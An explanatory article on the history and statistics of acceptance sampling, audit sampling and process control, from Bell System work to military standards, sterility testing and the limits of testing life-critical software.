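# Acceptance sampling, audit sampling and Deming's critique of mass inspection

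## What are sampling inspection and process control, and where did they come from?

Sampling inspection and process control are two ways of managing quality when a factory or office produces more work than anyone can check. In sampling inspection, an inspector checks a small part of the finished work and uses the results to decide whether to accept all of it. In process control, people track how results vary during the work and change their methods when the results shift or are steady but too poor. Engineers in the Bell System, the American telephone network run by AT&T, developed both methods in the 1920s. Financial auditors adopted statistical sampling decades later.

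By the 1920s, inspection had become a large occupation. Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, built nearly all of the telephone network's equipment at its Hawthorne Works near Chicago. At its peak, around 1928, the factory employed more than 40,000 people, including 5,200 in the quality department, according to Juran (1995), in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States*. The network's equipment contained more than 110,000 different kinds of parts. Some tests also destroy the item tested. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, pointed out that a fuse must be blown to find out how quickly it blows. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of bullets. Testing every bullet would leave an army with none to fire, but if it tests none, it may discover the duds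 in battle.

### Items, batches and random samples

An item is one unit that someone can check, such as a lamp or an invoice. A batch, which engineers call a lot, is a set of items that the checker accepts or rejects together. The error rate, written p, is the fraction of items that are wrong. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, used the example of 1,000 lamps, 10 of which give too little light, so p is 0.01, or 1%. They wanted each batch to come from a single source and, as far as anyone could judge, from the same working conditions.

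Their calculations also required a random sample. The physical method they described was to number the pieces in the batch, write the same numbers on identical chips, mix the chips thoroughly in a bowl and draw out as many as the sample needs. The inspector then examines the pieces whose numbers were drawn.

A small case shows why this trouble is worthwhile. Suppose a pile holds ten invoices, two of them wrong, and a checker will look at three. The checker could draw 120 different sets of three, and 56 of them contain neither wrong invoice. If the draw is random, every set is equally likely, so the chance of missing both errors is 56 in 120, or about 47%. Because the chips are mixed, that chance doesn't depend on where in the pile the wrong invoices lie or who wrote them.

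Now suppose the checker just takes the top three. The chance of missing both errors then depends on how the pile grew. The wrong invoices are on top if they came in last and at the bottom if they came in first, and the checker doesn't know how likely either is. A hand-picked sample can still be useful, because an experienced auditor who pulls out the odd-looking invoices may well find more errors than a random draw would. But the auditor can't use two errors among three odd-looking invoices to estimate how many there are among the ordinary ones.

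Dodge and Romig acknowledged that a buyer who gives up 100% inspection, the checking of every item, can no longer make sure that each piece is right. They thought sampling suited cases where that was tolerable, such as parts that would go through further tests later. They warned that sampling might not be suitable for a characteristic that was vital to the product and could feasibly be checked on every item.

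### From Hawthorne to the military standard

A master craftsman used to inspect the shop's goods before selling them. Factories at first kept inspectors inside the production departments. In Juran's account, the drive for productivity that followed Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" in the late nineteenth century damaged quality, so factory managers moved the inspectors into separate central departments. As a result, when a bad product reached a customer, senior managers commonly asked the chief inspector, "Why did you let this get out?" and less often asked the production manager why the department had made it that way.

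Walter Shewhart, a physicist who joined Western Electric in 1918, approached the problem from the production side. He traced it back to the first interchangeable parts of about 1787, when manufacturers tried to make every part to an exact size. They couldn't, and by about 1870 they were using upper and lower limits instead, which a worker could check with a pair of gauges. Some parts always fell outside the limits, and both scrapping them and looking for the causes cost money. Shewhart wanted to know how long looking for causes was worth the money, and how many items an engineer had to test when testing destroyed them. He began to answer these questions in a memorandum of 16 May 1924, which contained a sketch of the first modern control chart, according to NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*

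Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, also at Bell, worked on the finished batches. Hawthorne already sampled a great deal, but by rule of thumb. In 1924 Bell engineers worked out the idea of a stated risk of accepting a bad batch, and in 1927 they added a limit on the average error rate left in the product after inspection. Dodge and Romig set out the theory in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) and published full tables in 1941. A user of the tables looks up how many items to check and how many errors to allow. If the sample contains more errors than that, somebody checks the rest of the batch. For batches of 1,000 pieces with a usual error rate of 0.45%, one of their plans needed only about 205 checks per batch on average. The designers also welcomed the rule's effect on departments whose work kept failing the sample, because heavy inspection costs gave them a reason to fix their processes.

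Accounts differ on how readily Western Electric adopted the control chart. The textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background* reports that Shewhart's methods soon became routine in the production divisions. Juran, who worked at the Hawthorne plant in those years, recalled that the chart aroused little interest there, and that sampling tables were the most fruitful product of the joint committee set up to apply statistics to inspection. Most of the plant's gauges only sorted good parts from bad, and its planners had no notion of measuring how much a process varied. Juran's account fits better with what happened elsewhere. According to the same textbook, only a dozen or so American mass-production industries were using statistical quality control in normal operation by 1937.

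Between the world wars, government inspectors checked every item of military product, according to Richter and Lorber (1994) in *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices*. This became unworkable as American aircraft production rose from 6,000 in 1940 to 85,000 in 1943. In 1942 the Army, with help from Bell, introduced sampling tables built around an "acceptable quality level", the worst average error rate that the buyer regards as satisfactory. A supplier whose work fell below that level faced stricter sampling and more returned batches. The armed forces issued a successor to these tables, MIL-STD-105A, in 1950, and revisions followed up to 105E in 1989. Companies and governments around the world adopted the standard, and its civilian descendants, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4 and ISO 2859-1, have replaced it. By 1994 Richter and Lorber were urging the Defense Department to rely more on controlled manufacturing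 processes and less on checks of finished goods.

Auditors learned of random sampling early but were slow to adopt it. The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1988 survey, dates accountants' knowledge of random sampling to 1933, when Lewis Carman published a simple probability model of the risk in audit tests. Practical work on the harder problem of estimating monetary errors began in the late 1950s with Kenneth Stringer of the firm Haskins & Sells. Tucker and Lordi (1997) suggest that the American accountants' institute looked into sampling partly because industry was already benefiting from it, and partly because some doubted whether the old tests of hand-picked items would survive a statistician's challenge in court. In February 1962 a committee of the institute declared that auditing standards permitted statistical sampling. They did not require it, and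 ten years later, in *Toward Standards for Statistical Sampling*, Stringer (1972) still wished the profession would move faster.

### How a control chart works

W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who edited Shewhart's 1939 book and later became the best-known critic of reliance on inspection, used a chart for one worker who makes wheels as an example in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (Deming, 1975). Each point is the average imbalance of three finished wheels, plotted from left to right in order of production. A line through the middle marks the overall average, about 125 gram-centimetres. Two control limits, one above the line and one below, come from a simple calculation on the worker's own output. By convention they are three standard deviations from the middle, far enough that ordinary chance variation will rarely carry a point past them.

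A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a specific problem. Points within the limits call for no adjustment, even though they vary. The limits are a compromise between adjusting a machine unnecessarily and missing one that needs attention.

This worker's points all lay inside the limits, so the process was in *statistical control*, meaning that its variation was stable and therefore predictable within limits. Shewhart's model for this state was again a bowl of numbered chips. If someone draws repeated handfuls, returning and mixing the chips each time, the handfuls will differ, but the differences follow known laws of chance, and drawing more carefully will not shrink them.

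The bowl serves a different purpose here than it did for Dodge and Romig. An inspector who samples a finished batch does the mixing, so the arithmetic holds however disorderly the production was. Nobody mixes the output of a process, so its future output will resemble its past output only if the process itself behaves like a bowl, and that needs evidence. Shewhart found that almost all the data he saw from "presumably the same essential conditions" failed the test. Deming therefore called statistical control an achievement, reached by removing causes of trouble one at a time.

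A process in statistical control can also produce bad work. Some of the wheels were still too far out of balance to meet the specification, the limit set for the product. Control limits are calculated from what the process does, so they can be far from specification limits, which are based on what somebody needs. (The chart also plotted averages of three, which scatter less than single wheels do.) The level and spread of quality that a process in statistical control can deliver is its *process capability*, and this process was not quite capable of meeting the specification. The worker could do nothing more about it. Deming calculated that practically every wheel would pass if the built-in faults fell to 75% of their present level, but that would take something like better machine settings or materials, which were for management to provide. He remarked elsewhere in the paper that a process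 can be in perfect statistical control in a climate of "mild but uniform carelessness".

Deming called these built-in faults *common causes*, because they affect everyone in the system. A *special cause* belongs to a particular worker, machine or event. At one small shoe manufacturer, the sewing machines constantly needed rethreading, and the company blamed careless operators. But the problem occurred on every machine, whoever was running it, because the owner had bought cheap thread.

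Telling special causes from chance variation takes some arithmetic when mistakes are spread unevenly. Deming looked at 150 truck drivers who had made 617 mistakes in a year, such as signing for ten cartons and collecting nine, an average of 4.1 per driver. If the mistakes were due to chance alone, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events. The square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about one half, so three standard deviations above the average is (√4.1 + 1.5)², or about 12. The seven drivers with 12 or more mistakes accounted for 18% of the total, and Deming treated them as a special cause. But he advised checking their routes and mileage before blaming them, and it turned out that they had driven unusually far.

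The company had been sending every driver the same warning letter after every mistake. Deming thought most of them were being reprimanded for faults of the system. His division of the remaining drivers is less well supported. Far more drivers made four or fewer mistakes than a Poisson distribution would predict, so the 150 drivers clearly did not all have the same underlying rate of mistakes. His estimate that the system caused about half of the losses also depends on how he chose to divide the groups. The limit of 12 is useful as a guide to where to look first.

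### Three questions to keep apart

Acceptance sampling is a way to decide whether a batch is good enough to accept. Dodge and Romig did not use the number of errors in a sample to estimate the batch's quality, and NIST likewise warns that estimation is not the main purpose.

An auditor who tests the total that customers owe a company wants to know whether the figure is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to change the judgement of a reasonable person who relies on it. The number of wrong items can be a very misleading measure of this. Forty invoices that are each a dollar out may not matter, while one invented invoice for a million dollars very likely does.

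A control chart gives evidence about whether the process that produced the work is sound. So does a compliance test, in which auditors check whether staff followed the prescribed procedures.

A good answer to one of these questions can go with a bad answer to another. A poor process can yield an excellent batch if someone removes the faulty items, but the next batch will need the same sorting. The wheel-maker's stable process still turned out a bad wheel now and then. Stringer made a similar point about company accounts. A clerk who skips a required approval raises the risk of a wrong payment, but the payment may still be correct, so a 5% rate of skipped procedures will rarely mean a 5% rate of errors in the books.

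People who delegate work to AI systems now face all three questions, because an AI system can produce code, documents and bookkeeping entries faster than its user can read them. The user has to decide whether today's output is fit to use, whether any particular record in it is right, and whether the same model, instructions and tools will do as well tomorrow.

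## What does it show when a batch passes a sampling plan?

A batch passes a sampling plan when a random sample of n items contains at most c errors. A pass is strong evidence that the batch isn't full of errors, because such a batch would be very unlikely to pass. A batch only somewhat worse than the buyer wanted would still be quite likely to pass, so a pass is weak evidence against that possibility. The strength of the evidence depends on n, c and the error rate, and the buyer can calculate it before anyone checks an item.

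### The chance of acceptance

Suppose an inspector checks 100 items (n = 100) and accepts the batch if at most two are wrong (c = 2). Suppose also that the batch is large, that 1% of its items are wrong, and that the inspector recognises every error. Each item in the sample then has a 0.01 probability of being wrong.

The probability that all 100 items in the sample are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. The probability that the first item is wrong and the other 99 are right is 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.0037. The error is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, so the probability of exactly one error is 100 times as large, or 0.370. Two errors can occupy 4,950 pairs of positions, each with a probability of 0.01² × 0.99⁹⁸, which comes to 0.185 in all. The inspector accepts the batch in all three cases, so the chance of acceptance is 0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185, or about 92%.

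The same reasoning works for any plan. The probability of exactly k errors in the sample is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. This is the binomial formula, and the *acceptance probability* is the sum of its values from k = 0 to k = c. With n = 100 and c = 2, it is 68% for a batch with 2% of its items wrong, 12% at 5% and 1% at 8%.

### Reading the operating characteristic curve

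The *operating characteristic curve* plots the probability of accepting a batch against the batch's true error rate. It starts at 100%, because any plan accepts a batch with no errors, and falls as the error rate rises. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the worst tolerable error rate and then drop straight to zero. Real curves fall gradually, and where they slope, the decision depends heavily on which items happen to be sampled. The plan above has an even chance of accepting a batch when about 2.7% of the items are wrong.

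Buyers and suppliers usually describe a curve by two of its points. One is at the acceptable quality limit (AQL), the highest average error rate that still counts as satisfactory, on which the Army based its wartime tables. If the AQL is 1%, this plan has a *producer's risk* of 8%, meaning that it rejects 8% of batches with exactly that error rate. The other point is at the limiting quality, an error rate so high that the plan should rarely accept a batch that has it. If the limiting quality is 5%, the plan has a *consumer's risk* of 12%, meaning that it accepts 12% of such batches. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, the customary values are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's. This plan has those risks at error rates of about 0.8% and 5.2%.

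Checking more items makes the curve steeper, and allowing more errors moves it to the right. Making the curve steeper can require a much larger sample. In the textbook's example, a buyer of 500-item batches wants to accept about 95% of those with a 5% error rate and only 20% of those with a 15% error rate. Checking 51 items and allowing five errors does this. If the buyer wants the 20% limit to apply at an 8% error rate instead, the sample grows to 226 items, nearly half the batch.

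Some buyers don't want to allow any errors. In 1996 the US Defense Department issued a standard, MIL-STD-1916, in which c is always zero, reasoning that companies committed to continuous improvement would not want plans that tolerate errors. But a batch can pass such a plan and still contain errors. Checking 44 items and allowing no errors protects the buyer against a 5.2% error rate about as well as the plan that checks 100 items and allows two. The 44-item plan takes less work, but it rejects about 36% of batches with a 1% error rate, compared with 8% for the 100-item plan.

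A buyer who sets only one error rate leaves one side with most of the risk, because the chances of passing and failing at that rate add up to 100%. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013) describes how US military testers often do this, with a requirement such as a failure rate of no more than 10%. With 50 trials and two failures allowed, a system that fails exactly 10% of the time passes only 11% of tests, which protects the buyer. But a system that fails 5% of the time passes only 54% of tests. Truett advised setting two failure rates, one that should pass and a higher one that should fail.

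### What the AQL and the consumer's risk do not mean

An AQL of 1% describes the average quality that a supplier should maintain over many batches. It does not guarantee that every accepted batch has at most 1% of its items wrong, though people often read it that way. The plan with 100 items and two allowed errors accepts 42% of batches in which 3% of items are wrong. *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963), the US Department of Defense standard known as MIL-STD-105D, warns in a note that the AQL alone "does not describe the protection to the consumer" for individual batches. The buyer has to look at the curve to find that protection. Under the standard, an AQL also gives a supplier no right to knowingly deliver defective items.

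The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Acceptance Sampling Plans* (1973) adopted the same plans but changed how buyers should choose among them. The commission wanted assurance about each batch, so its buyers started with the limiting quality and the consumer's risk and looked for a plan whose curve passed through that point. If a single bad item would have serious and unacceptable consequences, they were to check every item, more than once if necessary, instead of sampling.

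A consumer's risk of 10% means that a bad batch has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that a passed batch is bad can be different, because it also depends on what share of incoming batches are bad.

Suppose a buyer receives 1,000 batches, 900 good ones with a 1% error rate and 100 bad ones with a 5.2% error rate. The plan accepts about 829 of the good batches and 10 of the bad ones, so about 1% of the accepted batches are bad. If 900 of the batches are bad instead, the plan accepts about 90 of them and 92 good ones, so nearly half of the accepted batches are bad. If a supplier sends only bad batches, every accepted batch is bad, although the consumer's risk is still 10%. Statisticians call the share of accepted batches that are bad the *Bayes consumer's risk*. *Three types of producer's and consumer's risks in the single sampling plan* (1998) derives it by treating the error rate as varying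 from batch to batch. To calculate it, a buyer needs information about the supplier that no single sample contains.

### Why the size of the batch hardly matters

The precision of a sample depends mainly on how many items it contains, so a larger batch doesn't need a proportionally larger sample. The Atomic Energy Commission gave the example of a plan that checks 20 items and allows no errors. If 5% of the items in a batch are wrong, the probability of acceptance is 35.5% for a batch of 1,000 and 35.8% for an infinitely large one. These are close because the chance that the next item is wrong depends on the fraction of wrong items left in the batch, and removing a few items from a large batch hardly changes that fraction.

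A rule such as "check a tenth of everything" therefore gives very uneven protection. Suppose an inspector follows it, rejects any batch whose sample contains an error, and receives batches with 5% of their items wrong. A batch of 100, with a sample of 10, has a 58% chance of passing. A batch of 1,000, with a sample of 100, has about a 0.4% chance. The rule results in too little checking for small batches and far more than is needed to judge very large ones.

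The size of the batch does matter when the sample is a large part of it. The binomial formula treats every draw as if the batch were unchanged, but each item that leaves a small batch alters what remains. In the earlier pile of ten invoices, a random sample of three had a 47% chance of missing both errors, but the binomial formula would give 0.8³, or 51%. For a batch of N items with D errors, the exact probability of finding k errors is

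C(D, k) × C(N − D, n − k) ÷ C(N, n)

This is the *hypergeometric formula*, which divides the number of possible samples that contain exactly k of the D errors by the total number of possible samples. For the plan with n = 100 and c = 2 and a 5% error rate, it gives an acceptance probability of about 11% when the batch contains 1,000 items, close to the binomial 12%. When the batch contains only 200 items, the probability falls to 5% because the inspector has seen half the batch.

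The hypergeometric formula applies to one particular batch with a fixed number of errors. The binomial formula is exact when p is the error rate of the process that makes the batches, so it suits a buyer who receives repeated shipments from the same supplier.

### Stopping early

An inspector who finds six errors in the first 20 items doesn't need to check the other 80. *Double sampling* builds this saving into the plan. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134 items, with three errors allowed, with the following procedure for a batch of 1,000:

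1. Check 88 items. Accept the batch if at most one is wrong, and reject it if four or more are wrong.
2. If two or three are wrong, check another 88. Accept the batch if the two samples together contain at most four errors, and otherwise reject it.

Both plans accept just under 8% of batches with a 5% error rate. At a 1% error rate, the single plan accepts 97% and the double plan 98%. The double plan needs an average of about 106 checks per batch at a 1% error rate and 113 at 5%. It saves the fewest checks on batches of middling quality, because they often require the second sample. At a 3% error rate, it needs an average of about 131 checks.

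*Multiple sampling* extends the procedure to several smaller samples, and *sequential sampling* allows a decision after every item. The usual stopping rule for sequential sampling, which the statistician Abraham Wald devised during the Second World War, compares two possible error rates, such as 1% and 5%. A wrong item is five times as likely if the true rate is 5%, so each error multiplies the evidence for 5% by five. A right item is slightly less likely at that rate, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. With the customary risks of 5% and 10%, the inspector rejects the batch when the running product reaches 18 and accepts it when the product falls to about 0.105.

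If the first 55 items are all right, the inspector can accept the batch. Each error adds about 39 right items to the number required. Three errors among the first 49 items are enough to reject the batch. The results could remain ambiguous until the inspector has checked every item, so most sequential plans require a decision after a fixed number of items.

These plans need more record-keeping, and they are impractical when results arrive slowly. A microbiological test on food can take two or three days, and a buyer may not be able to wait that long to find out whether a second sample is needed.

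### Sorting the rejected batches

Dodge and Romig intended rejected batches to be checked in full. Inspectors can then replace every defective item they find with a good one, and do the same for defective items in the samples from accepted batches. This makes it possible to calculate the *average outgoing quality*, the average share of defective items in everything that leaves inspection.

If the sorters find every error, rejected batches leave with none. Accepted batches still contain errors, but only among the N − n items that nobody checked. The average outgoing error rate is therefore the acceptance probability × p × (N − n)/N. The table applies this formula to batches of 2,000 and the plan with n = 100 and c = 2.

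| Error rate before inspection | Batches accepted | Average error rate after inspection | Average number of items checked per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 0.47% | 127 |
| 1% | 92% | 0.87% | 251 |
| 2% | 68% | 1.29% | 714 |
| 3% | 42% | 1.20% | 1,202 |
| 5% | 12% | 0.56% | 1,775 |
| 8% | 1% | 0.09% | 1,979 |

As incoming work gets worse, the outgoing error rate rises at first, because errors remain in accepted batches, and then falls, because the plan sends nearly all the worst batches for sorting. Its highest value, about 1.3%, is the *average outgoing quality limit*. However bad the incoming work is, the long-run average after inspection can't exceed this figure. A plan that checks only 50 items and also allows two errors has a limit of about 2.7%.

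Very little of this improvement comes from the sample itself. When 5% of incoming items are wrong, people check an average of 1,775 of every 2,000, so the buyer gets good work by paying for almost complete inspection. The limit is also an average over many batches. A batch that passes with a 3% error rate still goes out with nearly all of its errors.

### Switching between plans

A buyer who receives a long series of batches can use the earlier results to decide how strictly to judge the next one. MIL-STD-105D did this with a set of *switching rules*:

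- Inspectors begin with a "normal" plan.
- If they reject two batches out of any five in a row, they move to a "tightened" plan.
- They return to the normal plan after accepting five batches in a row.
- If ten consecutive batches remain on tightened inspection, sampling should stop until the supplier has taken steps to improve the work.

Inspectors may use a "reduced" plan, with smaller samples, after accepting ten batches in a row, provided that those samples contained few errors, production is steady and the buyer agrees. The Department of Defense's 1989 revision, *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, changed the stopping rule so that inspectors stop after rejecting five batches during a period of tightened inspection.

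For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an AQL of 1.5%, the normal plan allows five errors in 125 items and the tightened plan allows three. At the AQL, the normal plan accepts about 99% of batches and the tightened plan about 88%. At a 4% error rate, the normal plan accepts 62% and the tightened plan 26%. So a supplier whose work gets worse and stays that way soon faces a much stricter test, but a single bad batch in a run of good ones is tested only under the normal plan. This is why the standard's protection applies to a series of batches, and why a buyer who uses a normal plan without the switching rules gets less protection than the standard intends.

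Brown and Rutemiller, in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling*, calculated how many batches the whole scheme would accept in the long run if a supplier's error rate stayed constant. They assumed that after each stop the next ten batches would count as rejected. For an AQL of 0.4%, the scheme accepted 83% of batches at the AQL with the smallest sample they studied and 98% with the largest. At three times the AQL, it accepted 40% and 13% respectively. Critics, especially Japanese manufacturers, had complained that the rules were too harsh on suppliers whose work was close to the AQL. The figures support that complaint for small samples, but small samples also let through a good deal of poor work. Changing the switching rules can shift some of the risk between supplier and buyer, but telling good batches from bad ones more reliably takes more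 checks.

The civilian standards keep this structure. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the third edition of ISO 2859-1 and replaced the 1999 edition. It lets buyers skip inspecting some batches, chosen at random, from suppliers with a consistently good record. It also replaces the printed operating characteristic curves with instructions for constructing them, so users now have to calculate what a plan protects against. In the United States, the American Society for Quality (ASQ, 2018) lists Z1.4:2003 (R2018) as the current edition of its standard. In *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, Vandenbemden (2026) reported in April that a revision of Z1.4 would follow the new ISO text. He described that text as still awaiting publication, but ISO's catalogue dates its publication to January 2026.

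### Pressure on the supplier

Returned batches put outside suppliers under the same kind of pressure that inspection costs put on Western Electric's own departments. ISO says one purpose of its standard is to put "economic and psychological pressure" on producers to keep their average error rate within the AQL. *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes that Ford bought so many parts in the early 1980s that it could demand proof of statistical control from its suppliers. A small company can't demand this, but it can send back batches that fail.

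The curve shows how strong the incentive is. Under the plan with 100 items and two allowed errors, a supplier with a 1% error rate has 8% of its batches returned. This rises to 32% at a 2% error rate and 88% at 5%. A supplier who wants no more than one batch in 100 returned must keep the error rate to about 0.44%, less than half the AQL.

This works only if a returned batch costs the supplier a significant amount of money. A supplier who can sell it to a less careful customer loses little. The pressure also doesn't help a supplier who doesn't know what is causing the errors. A supplier can also get around the plan simply by sending the same batch back unchanged and hoping for a luckier sample. A batch with 5% of its items wrong has a 12% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 47% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. MIL-STD-105D therefore allowed a supplier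 to resubmit a rejected batch only after re-examining every item and removing or correcting the defective ones.

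## How many items must be checked to find a rare serious error?

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a checker has to look at about 3 ÷ p randomly chosen items, where p is the error rate. That is about 300 items if one in 100 is wrong, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 is wrong. Errors that do great harm even if they happen only once can therefore be far too rare for an ordinary sample to find.

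### The chance of seeing at least one

A random sample of n items contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, checking 100 items at random gives a 63% chance of finding at least one error. Such a sample contains one error on average, but some samples contain two or three and others contain none.

The number of checks, n, that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The numerator is very close to −3 and, for small p, the denominator is very close to −p, so n is approximately 3 ÷ p. The exact figures, rounded up, are as follows.

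| Error rate | Checks for a 50% chance of seeing an error | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These figures assume that the checker recognises every error. Someone who overlooks half of them needs about twice as many checks.

By the same arithmetic, if a checker looks at n items and finds nothing wrong, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, for samples larger than 30, as a reminder of how little a clean record can prove. For a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster, the upper limit on the disaster rate is about 3%, or one in every 33 operations.

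Like the consumer's risk, the 95% describes the method. If the true rate were above the limit, there would be less than a 5% chance of checking that many items without finding an error. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below the limit.

If a batch contains one bad item, the chance that a random sample includes it equals the share of the batch sampled. A buyer who wants a 95% chance of finding that item must therefore check 95% of the batch, or 950 items out of 1,000. If there are two bad items and finding either is enough, the share falls to about 78%. With ten, it is about 26%.

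Sampling therefore does very little for a buyer whose suppliers are already excellent. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) considers a customer who has received a million parts, three of them defective, and now receives another 1,000. Without any checking, the new batch has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. If the customer checks 260 parts and finds them all good, the chance rises to 99.7%. Reaching 99.9% takes 760 checks with no defects found. Baudin preferred gauges and mistake-proofing devices built into production, because they apply to every part. Finding a defective part would be strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and Baudin would then check everything until the supplier had fixed the problem.

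### Frequent small errors and rare large ones

An office might check 200 randomly chosen items for two kinds of error. One affects 3% of items and costs $20 each time. The other affects one item in 5,000 and costs $500,000.

| | Small error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 0.02% |
| Cost of one error | $20 | $500,000 |
| Expected loss per item | $0.60 | $100 |
| Chance that 200 checks find one | 99.8% | 4% |
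| Checks needed for a 95% chance | 99 | 14,978 |

The serious error costs the office about 167 times as much on average as the $20 errors do, but the sample will almost certainly miss it. A manager who reads the report will probably spend the next month on the $20 errors because those are the ones it lists.

A clean sample is also much stronger evidence against the small errors than against the serious ones. Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the process has a given fault. If 200 checks turn up none of the small errors, the chance that the process has that fault drops to about 0.2%. If they turn up none of the serious ones, the chance drops only to 49%.

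Repeating the sample every month helps, but slowly. If the office handles 10,000 items a month and checks 200, each serious error has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The office makes about two serious errors a month, so it would need about 17 months to have an even chance of catching one. By then it would have made about 35, costing about $17 million.

The manager should use everything known about the process and weigh the whole range of plausible error rates, instead of treating the highest rate that the sample allows as an estimate. After 200 clean checks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%, which would mean an expected loss of $7,500 per item, 75 times the real figure. An office that believed this might shut down a worthwhile operation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and warns that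 upper limits can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions.

### Injectable drugs and the sterility test

Makers of injectable drugs have faced this problem for decades. A living microbe in a vial can cause a dangerous infection, but testing a vial for microbes uses it up. In the standard sterility test, the tester puts the contents of some vials into a nutrient medium, directly or after filtering them, and waits to see whether anything grows.

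Prince, in *USP Sterility Test*, tabulated how often a test of 20 units would reveal a contaminated batch. The test detects contamination about 2% of the time if one unit in 1,000 carries microbes, and about 18% of the time if one in 100 does. Even when one unit in ten carries microbes, more than one batch in ten passes. To support a limit of one contaminated unit in a million by testing alone, a manufacturer would have to test about three million units and find none contaminated.

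Until 1955, the US Pharmacopeia, the American book of drug standards, did not indicate that a sample's result should apply to the whole batch. Its publisher, USP, now states in *Sterility Tests* that a satisfactory sterility test result "only indicates that no contaminating microorganism has been found in the sample", and that assurance about the batch comes primarily from validating the process that made it. USP also defines a batch's sterility as a probability, because nobody can establish that every unit is free of living organisms. BioPharm International's *Addressing Limitations of Sterility Testing* (2022) notes that the European standard contains much the same warning.

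Validation works because engineers can make surviving microbes, which are normally rare, common enough to measure. They put many spores, tougher than the microbes they expect in the product, inside the items and run the steriliser. Suppose they start with a million spores per item and find that each minute of steam kills 90% of those still alive. After six minutes, an average of one spore per item survives. If the killing continues at the same rate, after twelve minutes only about one item in a million will contain a living spore. The risk for ordinary product should be even lower, because it starts with fewer and weaker microbes.

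The engineers can observe the first six minutes. They calculate the rest, so the figure of one in a million depends on the assumptions that microbes keep dying at the same rate and that every later load gets the same treatment. A cracked vial can also let microbes in after sterilisation. The sterility test is still useful for catching gross failures, such as a load that never went through the steriliser.

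### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers ran into the same limit when computers took over tasks such as flying aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli applied the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ to a program that receives n inputs and fails on each with probability p. One of their examples was a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testing one copy until its first failure would take about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

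Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by modelling how much an observer should learn from watching a program work. If the observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees the program run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for at least another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). The program therefore has a 50:50 chance of lasting another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

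Littlewood and Strigini noted that even a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Engineers could try to get the assurance another way, by fixing bugs as they appear and projecting the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough for the ten-hour flight, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

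Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Engineers could test for shared failures directly, but these also have to be extremely rare, so confirming that they are would again take a huge number of tests.

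A good track record doesn't add enough evidence either. If a development method has produced ten successes in ten projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of success. A mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its formal description, but the description may be wrong about the world. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all this evidence would support claims that were somewhat stronger but still far from strong. They suggested designing systems to depend less on any one program, for instance by adding separate safety mechanisms. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, designers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

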